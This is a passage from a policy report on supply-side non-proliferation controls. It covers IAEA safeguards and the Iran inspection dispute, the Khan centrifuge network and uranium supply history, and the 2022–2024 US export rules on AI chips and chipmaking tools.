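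Comprehensive agreements had always covered undeclared material in principle, but the IAEA had little information to help find it and few rights to search for it. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in the system to the years after 1991. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could adopt some of the new measures under its existing authority. The others needed each state's consent, and in 1997 the agency put them into a model agreement, the Additional Protocol.

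A state with a protocol in force has to report on more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines. Inspectors can also visit places that hold no declared material and take environmental samples there. They still may not sample wide areas of a country in search of unknown plants until the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approves the method.

According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an additional protocol in force on 30 June 2025. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 47 states without nuclear weapons had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no additional protocol at the end of 2024, and four (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) had neither.

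The protocol affects how much the IAEA is willing to conclude. For 2024, the agency found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. The broader finding means that the agency evaluated all its information and saw no sign of hidden work, but it does not prove that there was none.

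### Iran since June 2025

Iran has a comprehensive agreement but has never brought a protocol into force. Its dispute with the agency began when inspectors detected uranium traces at sites that Iran had not declared. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says that its programme has always been peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating with the investigation.

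Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, but the agency stopped work and withdrew them for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agency report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), describes what followed. In September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to many undamaged sites that autumn, but on 20 November, the day the board adopted another resolution, Iran declared the agreement void. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. Since then the only visit the agency has reported was to the Bushehr power plant in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

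The agency's report of 13 November 2026 shows that it can no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. When inspectors last had the figures, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Business Times, in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, reported that inspectors cannot locate this stock or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency has an opening inventory but no later figures, so it wrote that it is "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

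This is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Before the 2025 strikes the agency had no indication of a systematic weapons programme, and it has said it believes more than 200 kg of the 60 percent uranium remains at one site. But the agency estimates that turning pure compounds of such uranium into weapon parts takes one to three weeks, and inspectors had not seen this material for seventeen months. If they return and find less than 440.9 kg, they may struggle to tell whether bombs destroyed the rest or someone removed it.

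On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day, and the plant has never been inspected. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, cites a Reuters report that the agency still cannot confirm the plant's exact location.

### What follows a finding

When inspectors find a serious problem, the IAEA's director general reports it to the board, which votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. The board can then report the state to the UN Security Council. In Iran's case, these steps took two separate resolutions almost fifteen months apart, according to The Straits Times article *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The second passed on 9 September 2026 with 23 votes in favour, three against (Russia, China and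 Niger) and eight abstentions.

The agency can withdraw its technical assistance from an offender, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. Eleven members had voted for it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). The United States maintains that the Council's earlier sanctions resolutions came back into effect in 2025, but the veto leaves no UN experts to report violations of them.

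Penalties were uncommon in earlier cases too. Before 2026 the board had reported six states to the Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya had disclosed their own violations, and the board reported them for information only. Iraq was already under sanctions for invading Kuwait. The Council took no action against Syria. It first sanctioned North Korea in 2006, thirteen years after the board's report and only after the country had tested a bomb. The Council sanctioned Iran within a year of the board's first report in 2006, the only case in which a finding led fairly directly to UN penalties.

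Governments have also acted outside the Council. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* reports that the February 2026 attack came a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. Iran argues that its enemies use the agency's findings as a pretext. Russia, China and Iran told the board in November that inspections could resume only once the fighting had ended and Iran had guarantees against further attacks. Iran has failed to explain the uranium traces since 2019, so the strikes do not account for the whole dispute. But they ended the near-daily inspections, and a government that expects attackers to use inspection reports to choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out.

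Safeguards are therefore easier to enforce in some cases than in others. A state that takes declared material while inspectors have access runs a serious risk of discovery, though the risk is lower at a large reprocessing plant. A hidden plant is harder to find, especially in a state without an Additional Protocol. Whether a state is punished after a finding of noncompliance depends mostly on its relations with the permanent members of the Security Council.

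## Uranium, enrichment and the Khan network

Safeguards apply to material and plants that a state already has. Suppliers can act earlier by refusing to sell the ore, the fuel or the machinery. Since 1944 Western governments have held near-monopolies on uranium ore, commercial enrichment and centrifuge technology, and have lost all three for different reasons.

### Buying up the ore

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy foreign uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into another bomb material. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. The two governments needed ore for their own weapons and wanted to deny it to others, above all the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves gathered information on more than fifty countries, and the project moved tens of millions of dollars through his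 personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress.

The Trust's most important deal was with Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had the richest known uranium mine. In September 1944 the Belgian government gave the two allies first claim on that ore for about ten years. Sweden, which had large deposits of poorer ore, turned down a similar approach in 1945.

In December 1945 Groves (1945) reported to Robert Patterson, the US secretary of war, that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it. He called Russian resources "far inferior" and thought the Soviet Union could probably not exploit them unless it completely disregarded the cost. He also warned that the Trust could never control all of the world's uranium.

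Groves's 97 percent figure covered only countries that were already mining. He estimated that the Trust nations held 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that a government might develop in ten years or more if it ignored cost, and that Russia and Argentina held the other 65 percent. His confidence therefore depended on Stalin being unwilling to pay the high cost of mining low-grade uranium.

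Soviet ore was scarce in 1945, and Western geologists knew little about the country's unexplored deposits. But Soviet scientists had earlier work to build on. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the Soviet bomb project back to a radium mine found in Central Asia at the end of the nineteenth century, and to the scientists who prospected for radioactive minerals over the following decades. Moscow also had sources that the Trust could not reach. In 1945 Soviet search teams in Germany found about a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds, close to the amount that Groves's memorandum treated as the minimum working stock for an atomic project. The Soviet Union then took over the output of mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany and used forced labour to expand mining at home.

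The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had first estimated, in October 1946, that the Soviets might begin producing a bomb between 1950 and 1953, though the analysts had very little evidence, according to a history published by the CIA. The historian Vince Houghton writes that by 1949 the consensus among American officials and scientists was that 1953 was the earliest probable date, almost four years after the actual test. Ore was only part of the error, because spies inside the Manhattan Project had also given Soviet designers a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

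The Trust probably delayed the Soviet bomb, because the first large Soviet reactor had to wait for enough uranium. Nobody can say by how much, but the delay can't have been longer than the five years between the Trust's founding and the Soviet test. The Trust did better at supplying its own side, since Congolese ore fed the American weapons programme for years. In the 1950s, governments paid prospectors so well that they found uranium in many countries, and ore stopped being a chokepoint.

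### The American enrichment monopoly

Enrichment was a better chokepoint because it required very large, expensive plants. The United States had built three for its weapons programme. From the 1950s, under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, it sold reactors and enriched fuel to other countries in return for promises of peaceful use and the right to inspect. Britain and France had also built enrichment plants for weapons, but outside the Soviet bloc only the United States could supply foreign power companies on a large scale.

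In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US enrichment plants, stopped taking orders. Utilities had rushed to sign long-term contracts, and the commission decided that it had already sold all the plants' capacity. It also told some foreign customers that their existing contracts were now conditional. One was Brazil, which signed an agreement with West Germany the next year for reactors and a fuel industry, including an enrichment plant.

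The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then required the remaining American customers without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, fourteen years before the NSG adopted the same condition. It also told the president to renegotiate existing agreements to give Washington more say over reprocessing. India had a contract for American fuel for its Tarapur power station and would not accept the new condition. The United States ended the supply, and France took it over in 1982.

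In the early 1970s the United States provided nearly all the enrichment that utilities outside the Soviet bloc bought, but by the mid-1980s its share was roughly half. The last of the three old American plants closed in 2013, and Urenco now owns the main commercial plant in the country. In the early 2020s Russia had a little over two-fifths of world enrichment capacity, Urenco about three-tenths, and France and China somewhat more than a tenth each. These shares are approximate, and the earlier ones measure sales while the later ones measure capacity.

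The dates only partly support the view that Washington drove its enrichment customers away. According to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany drew up a declaration of principles on joint enrichment in November 1968 and agreed to found Urenco in March 1969. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they signed the Treaty of Almelo, the basis for their collaboration, in March 1970. France and several partners founded a second enrichment company, Eurodif, in 1973, and by then the Soviet Union was also selling enrichment to Western utilities. All of this happened before the United States closed its order book. European governments already wanted their own fuel industry and did not want to depend on one foreign supplier. American actions in 1974 and 1978 gave the new companies customers and showed that their founders had been right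 about the risk of such dependence.

Cost mattered more later. The American plants used an old process that consumed far more electricity than Urenco's centrifuges, and electricity became expensive after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities also cancelled many reactors, which left too much enrichment capacity and let the remaining buyers choose among suppliers. The United States spent heavily on successors but never got one into production. It abandoned a centrifuge plant in Ohio in 1985. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, recounts that the company that had taken over American enrichment gave up its laser project in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. But price cannot be the whole explanation either, because Eurodif won its customers with the same process as the Americans.

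Unreliable supply probably explains why customers began to leave when they did, and cost explains why the American share kept falling afterwards. In both phases the United States lost sales and leverage over its buyers' nuclear programmes. India, for example, bought from France after the United States refused to supply it.

### A. Q. Khan's designs

American officials saw early that the centrifuge could end the chokepoint. A February 1960 document in the Wilson Center's digital archive warned that the technology would let as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries produce uranium-235 for nuclear weapons. That year Washington persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research.

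The secrecy failed in Amsterdam, where Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working in 1972 for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He had access to centrifuge designs and helped translate German documents about them. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and at the end of 1975 he went home with copied designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly summoned him.

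The list of suppliers was nearly as useful as the designs. Pakistan's buyers ordered components from companies across Western Europe, often legally, because the control lists of the 1970s left out dual-use goods. In 1978, Britain discovered that a company there had sold Pakistan electrical equipment for its centrifuges, and only then added the equipment to its list. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), China also gave Pakistan a bomb design, help with enrichment, and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs.

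Pakistan needed most of a decade to start producing weapons-grade uranium, even with stolen designs, foreign parts and Chinese help. It had done so by the mid-1980s, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### The network's customers

Khan then began to sell the kind of technology he had learned to buy. Iran acquired centrifuge designs and sample parts from his associates in 1987 and bought more in the 1990s. North Korea received a small number of centrifuges, which Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later put at about two dozen. Libya, which began buying in 1997, placed the largest order, for a plant of some ten thousand centrifuges. The network also gave Libya documents for a nuclear weapon.

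Khan's network ran through Dubai. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, South Africa and Switzerland made or finished the components, and intermediaries combined the shipments, so officials in any one country saw only a small order for metal parts. Historians still disagree about how much Pakistan's military and governments knew. Khan ran a state laboratory and could use army aircraft, which makes it hard to believe he acted entirely alone, but Pakistan has always maintained that he did.

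Before the Khan network came to light, Ellis (2001) described in *Beyond Nonproliferation* how poorer countries were becoming exporters of missiles and other weapons technology, and how traditional controls might make this trade slower or more costly but largely failed to stop it. Braun and Chyba later called such groups of sellers "proliferation rings", whose members help one another and no longer need the established exporters.

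Two investigations exposed Khan. In 2003 IAEA inspectors in Iran found particles of enriched uranium that Iran, by its own account, could not have produced. Iran said they came from imported equipment. American and British intelligence had been following the network for several years, with help from a Swiss engineer at the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 they arranged for a ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, which was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December and then handed over equipment and papers that identified the sellers.

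Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan remained under house arrest until 2009, and Pakistan never allowed foreign investigators to question him. Three members of the Swiss family who had worked for him pleaded guilty in 2012, but none served more time than they had already spent in custody. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on national export controls.

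Supplier controls were hard to enforce against the Khan network, which sold for about sixteen years until spies, rather than licensing officers, broke it up. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded that even states inside the multilateral regimes needed to enforce their controls better. It noted that Iran and Libya had nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants while under full-scope safeguards, though without the Additional Protocol. Arrests closed many of the network's businesses but could not recover the designs, and the institute judged that Iran and North Korea might be able to continue with little more outside help.

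### Kemp's study and the years that controls buy

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the State Department, thinks a determined state does not need a supplier like Khan. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign assistance or controlled imports.

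Published summaries count the cases slightly differently. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp refers to 21 programmes and to interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who agrees with most of Kemp's argument, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. On either count, about two-thirds of the countries succeeded.

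Centrifuges once required the best engineering available, but Kemp argues that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s because ordinary industry improved while the basic machine stayed the same. Small plants are also very hard to detect, which weakens safeguards. Yet most countries that mastered the technology, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp infers that governments should worry less about access to technology and more about why states want nuclear weapons, whether for security or for status.

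Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. He accepts that they keep states from building high-performance centrifuges and help to block other routes to a bomb. Jenkins summarises him as saying that controls also make the work harder, because a state has to develop the machines itself and solve the problems that follow. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back, and where obstacles to buying technology made this worse. He and the defenders of controls agree that controls cause delay, but disagree about how long it lasts and how much policy should depend on it.

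The cases give some support to defenders of export controls. Pakistan needed most of a decade. Iran bought its first designs in 1987 but did not enrich uranium in a linked group of centrifuges until 2006. Libya spent heavily for years and never had a working plant. But export controls did not cause all of this delay. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, its programme was badly managed at first, and it suspended enrichment for part of the period after 2003 while it negotiated with European governments.

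Kemp's sample includes only countries that had centrifuge programmes, so it cannot show how many governments considered the cost and difficulty and never began. A count of successes also does not show how many years each one took.

In a different defence of controls, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) considers the market as a whole and argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers act as a cartel. Without a cartel, sellers compete for customers, and competition grows fiercer as the number of sellers rises. Gheorghe uses this to explain why far fewer states have nuclear weapons than forecasters once expected. She also expects suppliers to cooperate less if rivalry between the great powers intensifies.

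Kemp would explain the same outcome by motives. Sweden and Italy are good evidence for him, because they had the capability and stopped. Libya and Iraq are better evidence that supply matters, because both wanted weapons and failed to make them. Neither pair is conclusive, since Sweden and Italy had friendly relations with the United States and Libya was unusually bad at engineering. Controls on centrifuges seem to have delayed weapons programs by years, mostly in weaker states, and other governments had to use that time to persuade the buyer to give up, as they did with Libya.

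### Giving up enrichment for fuel

If a state can eventually build centrifuges, suppliers can still try to persuade it not to. They offer reactors and dependable fuel, and the buyer agrees not to enrich. A country with a few reactors loses little money by agreeing, because buying enrichment is cheaper than building a plant, but it gives up independence and the option of a bomb. The American record of 1974 and 1978 is one reason for buyers to doubt a promise of fuel. The IAEA has tried to answer that doubt with a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which received its first fuel in 2019. A country can buy from the reserve if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Many developing countries were suspicious of such schemes, and the IAEA does not require buyers to renounce enrichment in return.

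The United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a "123 agreement" after the relevant section of the Atomic Energy Act. Non-proliferation experts came to call these terms the "gold standard", according to i24NEWS's *Trump approves deal with Saudi Arabia allowing them to enrich uranium*. A South Korean company, not an American one, then won the contract to build the country's reactors at Barakah.

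Saudi Arabia would not accept the same terms. It negotiated with the United States for more than a decade, and according to Mondaq's *United States Opens A New Chapter In Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, successive administrations and members of Congress argued over whether to insist on the gold standard. The two governments signed an agreement without it on 22 July 2026. Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the deal would run for about 30 years, cover American reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, and allow the kingdom to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

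The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) finds that the agreement could lead to uranium enrichment of up to 20 percent, possibly with American technology. It also finds that the agreement does not require an Additional Protocol, which the NSG normally expects of a state that buys enrichment equipment. A bilateral inspection arrangement takes the protocol's place, but it appears to cover only sites where the two countries cooperate. Two side letters on implementation remain classified. The association opposes the deal as it stands and expects it to weaken the terms of later agreements with other countries.

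Saudi enrichment would not start soon. It depends on a two-year joint study of whether a Saudi plant would be commercially viable, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. Supporters of the deal argue that American companies and inspectors will have more influence inside the kingdom than outside it. Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to Russia or China instead.

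That threat is stronger than it would have been in 1970, when the United States had almost no competitors in enrichment. But the lost monopoly does not explain why the Emirates agreed and the Saudis refused, since the United States had lost it long before 2009 and the Emirates also had other suppliers. The Emirates had announced before signing that they did not want to enrich. Saudi Arabia does want to, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb his country would follow "as soon as possible". Kemp's emphasis on motives fits these two cases better than an explanation based on suppliers alone.

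The Trump administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August, starting a review of 90 days in session. Opponents would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The president has said that the deal also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states normalised relations with Israel, but the text contains no such condition. On 3 December AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month, although the Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections, could still obstruct it. The outcome will matter to the Emirates because their 2009 agreement allows them to ask Washington for new talks if another state in the Middle East gets better terms.

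## The US chip and tool rules of 2022 to 2024

The United States lost control of enrichment supply once buyers could turn to suppliers it could not restrict. With chips, it has tried to apply its own law to foreign suppliers. BIS issued its main rules on 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024, and it used the two later rounds largely to close gaps that companies had found. Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the speed of the chip, the type of tool, what the buyer's factory makes, who the buyer is, and whether American technology went into a foreign product. An exporter has to check all of these, because a sale that one restriction allows may need a licence under another.

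### Chip thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added entry 3A090 to the bureau's list of controlled goods. The entry covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and that scored at least 4,800 when their trillions of operations per second were multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The transfer rate mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. The bureau expected about 1,600 more licence applications a year and applied a presumption of denial to most of them.

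Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with data transfer rates below the limit. Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that some chips outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. CSIS adds that a manufacturer could also understate the transfer rate, or sell a chip whose rate the buyer could adjust later. So BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer rate from the test. In reply to a public comment in the same document, BIS wrote, apparently by mistake, that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the new text of 3A090 does not contain it.

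The 2023 rule also gave the measure of speed its present name, total processing performance, and a clearer formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and these steps make up most of the work in running a neural network. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication. A chip can usually handle twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length keeps the score about the same for both. In BIS's own example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses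 the highest score.

The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. BIS does not count the doubled figure that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip the zeros. The H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule, performs about 148 trillion operations a second, or 74 trillion steps. Its TPP is 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the threshold.

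Without a further test, a manufacturer could have avoided the threshold by making smaller chips. If Nvidia split the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, and a buyer could order four times as many. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 19.5, and each smaller chip would have the same density. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

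The two measures together divide data-centre chips into tiers:

| Data-centre chip | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,799 and density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,799 and density of 1.6 to 5.91 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,799 and density of 3.2 to 5.91 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

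The H20 is about as large as the H100 but has fewer working cores, so its density is only 2.9. It fell short of the third row's threshold by 32 points of TPP and the fourth row's by 0.3 of density. Nvidia could sell it in China without even notifying BIS until April 2025, when the government told the company it needed a licence.

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their total processing performance is below 4,800. Above that, the exporter must notify BIS. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the 2023 test covers many chips that are not needed to train the most advanced AI models, including fast gaming chips.

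### Tools and memory

The 2022 rule restricted chipmaking machines by exact specification. One entry covers equipment that can fill openings narrower than 40 nanometres with tungsten or cobalt, without gaps, at less than 500 °C. Such entries resemble those on the NSG's dual-use list, since they are meant to pick out the few machines that matter from many similar ones.

BIS added a much broader control based on what the buyer's factory makes. An exporter needs a licence for anything under American jurisdiction, including ordinary spare parts, if it knows the product will help to make chips at a factory in China that produces advanced ones. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* gives the thresholds as 16/14 nanometres for logic chips, 128 layers for flash memory and 18 nanometres for DRAM, a computer's working memory. For logic chips, the nanometre figure is the name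 of a manufacturing generation, and smaller is newer. Sales of parts for building chipmaking tools in China also need a licence. BIS presumes denial, but it decides case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries.

A control that depends on what a factory makes is easy to evade unless there is agreement on where the factory ends. CSIS describes two plants of SMIC, China's largest foundry, one for advanced chips and one for older ones, joined by an automated overhead track for moving wafers. An exporter could say that a machine was for the older plant. In 2024 BIS responded by warning exporters, in "Red Flag 27", about any plant physically connected to an advanced one.

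The 2024 round extended controls further into older technology. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added eight entries to its control list and revised eight more, covering tools, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and related software. Some of the new entries are for "node-agnostic" tools, which factories use to make both old and new generations of chips. BIS wanted to stop Chinese foundries from using multiple exposures to make advanced chips on older lithography machines.

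The memory controls address how fast data reaches the processor, which TPP does not measure. The H20, for example, has a low TPP but was optimised for memory bandwidth and for running finished AI models, which depends heavily on memory. In 2024 BIS restricted HBM sales to China. Huawei's main AI processors still relied on HBM from Samsung at the time, according to CSIS, and Chinese manufacturers had not mastered that generation. Two South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, so the control depends on BIS's power over foreign goods.

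### American engineers

Since 12 October 2022, "US persons" have needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. The term covers American companies, as well as citizens and permanent residents wherever they live and whoever employs them. The restriction applies even to goods outside American jurisdiction. An American engineer at a European company, for example, needs a licence to service a European machine at such a factory. The rule is strictly a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, though people often call it a ban. BIS expected only five applications a year, so it probably assumed that nearly everyone affected would stop work.

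BIS used a power meant to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction to restrict Americans from servicing commercial chip factories in China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to control Americans' support for nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Existing rules generally applied only if the person knew that the work would contribute to such a weapon. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion makes this hard to know, so Americans should need a licence even when they cannot determine what the chips are for.

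Triolo objects that American companies had to withdraw their staff from Chinese factories and now know much less about what happens there. This hurts the US government, which relies partly on industry to learn how far China has advanced.

### The Entity List

The Entity List names companies and institutions that need a licence for goods others may buy freely. BIS can list an organisation if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that its activities threaten American national security or foreign policy interests. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

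In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. One was the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build two supercomputers that the United States believed were used in nuclear explosive activities. BIS also introduced a control on supercomputers, whoever owns them. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion double-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a large house.

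In December 2024 BIS added 140 names to its Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) notes that nine of these and seven organisations already listed also faced special limits on foreign-made goods. CSIS describes the 16 as companies connected with Huawei that were critical to China's effort to make its own chips.

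The list's weakness is that it applies only to the names on it. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei also transferred some research teams and advanced technology to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, so it could buy American technology again. As of September 2025, BIS had not listed ChangXin Memory Technologies either, although the company was leading China's attempt to make HBM.

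### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods that BIS wants to restrict but that never pass through the United States. Under the basic test described in Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024), a foreign-made item is subject to American regulations if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it or the plant's essential machines are such a product. Each version of the rule adds a second test based on the item's destination or recipient.

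Suppose a company in Beijing designs an AI chip with a TPP of 5,000 and sends the design to a foundry in Taiwan that uses American machines. Because the chips exceed the threshold and the foundry knows they will go to China, it needs a US licence to ship them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power in 2020 against companies that made chips for Huawei. In 2022 it created new versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and applied a third to the 28 listed organisations. It explained that many supercomputer parts rely on American technology but are made elsewhere, so ordinary export controls would miss them. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two more versions, one for chipmaking tools and one for the 16 organisations with special limits. Until then, a company could legally make a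 restricted tool in an overseas factory and sell it to an advanced Chinese plant, even a listed one, as long as no American helped make, sell, install or service it. According to CSIS, a single American chip can now be enough to bring a foreign-made tool under the regulations.

Nuclear suppliers also try to control goods after they leave the country, but they rely on conditions of supply, such as a buyer's promise not to resell enrichment equipment without consent. BIS needs no such promise from a foreign manufacturer and can apply a new version of the rule to a foundry that bought its American machines years earlier.

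### How large a lead

In September 2022 Sullivan rejected the previous "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, and called for "as large a lead as possible". BIS gave narrower reasons in the rule it issued three weeks later, citing military and police uses of advanced computing in China, including the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, and the surveillance of citizens. In 2023 a commenter quoted Sullivan's words and warned that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it alienated its allies. BIS replied that its controls were consistent with Sullivan's policy and responded to advances that could serve "the most sensitive national security activities".

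The two aims can require different controls. Another commenter pointed out that most Chinese military systems use older chips made in China. BIS accepted that some weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but argued that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design do. If BIS were concerned only with these uses, it could in principle set a threshold based on what they require and keep it there. A policy of having the largest possible lead has no such limit, since controlling almost any advanced chip or tool contributes to the lead.

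The Biden administration described its approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China and technology policy, argues that the policy went wrong because the controls have grown to cover most of the semiconductor supply chain. He points out that 16/14-nanometre chips were not advanced even in October 2022, when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. He also says that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the first rule, and that supporters still cannot say what security the United States has gained in return for lost sales and Chinese retaliation, such as Beijing's April 2025 restrictions on rare earths.

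Triolo's clients may have an interest in looser rules, but the record supports him on scope. Between 2022 and 2024 BIS extended its controls to memory, packaging tools, older generations of equipment and dozens of countries besides China. Some of this expansion only restored the rules' original purpose. For instance, removing the transfer rate criterion put the A800 and H800 under restrictions that BIS had meant to apply to chips of that speed from the start. The restrictions on tools that also make older chips are harder to explain that way. The cost-benefit question is more difficult for both sides, because it requires estimating what Chinese companies would have achieved with unlimited American chips.

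### Moving thresholds and fixed quantities

Nuclear controls have a stable target because physics largely fixes the amount of fissile material a bomb needs. The IAEA can therefore plan inspections around the same significant quantities year after year: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The NSG does revise its equipment lists, as it did for turboexpanders in 2025, but the material that the equipment produces stays the same. The material's quality matters as well as its quantity, since no amount of reactor fuel at 4 percent uranium-235 will make a bomb until someone enriches it further.

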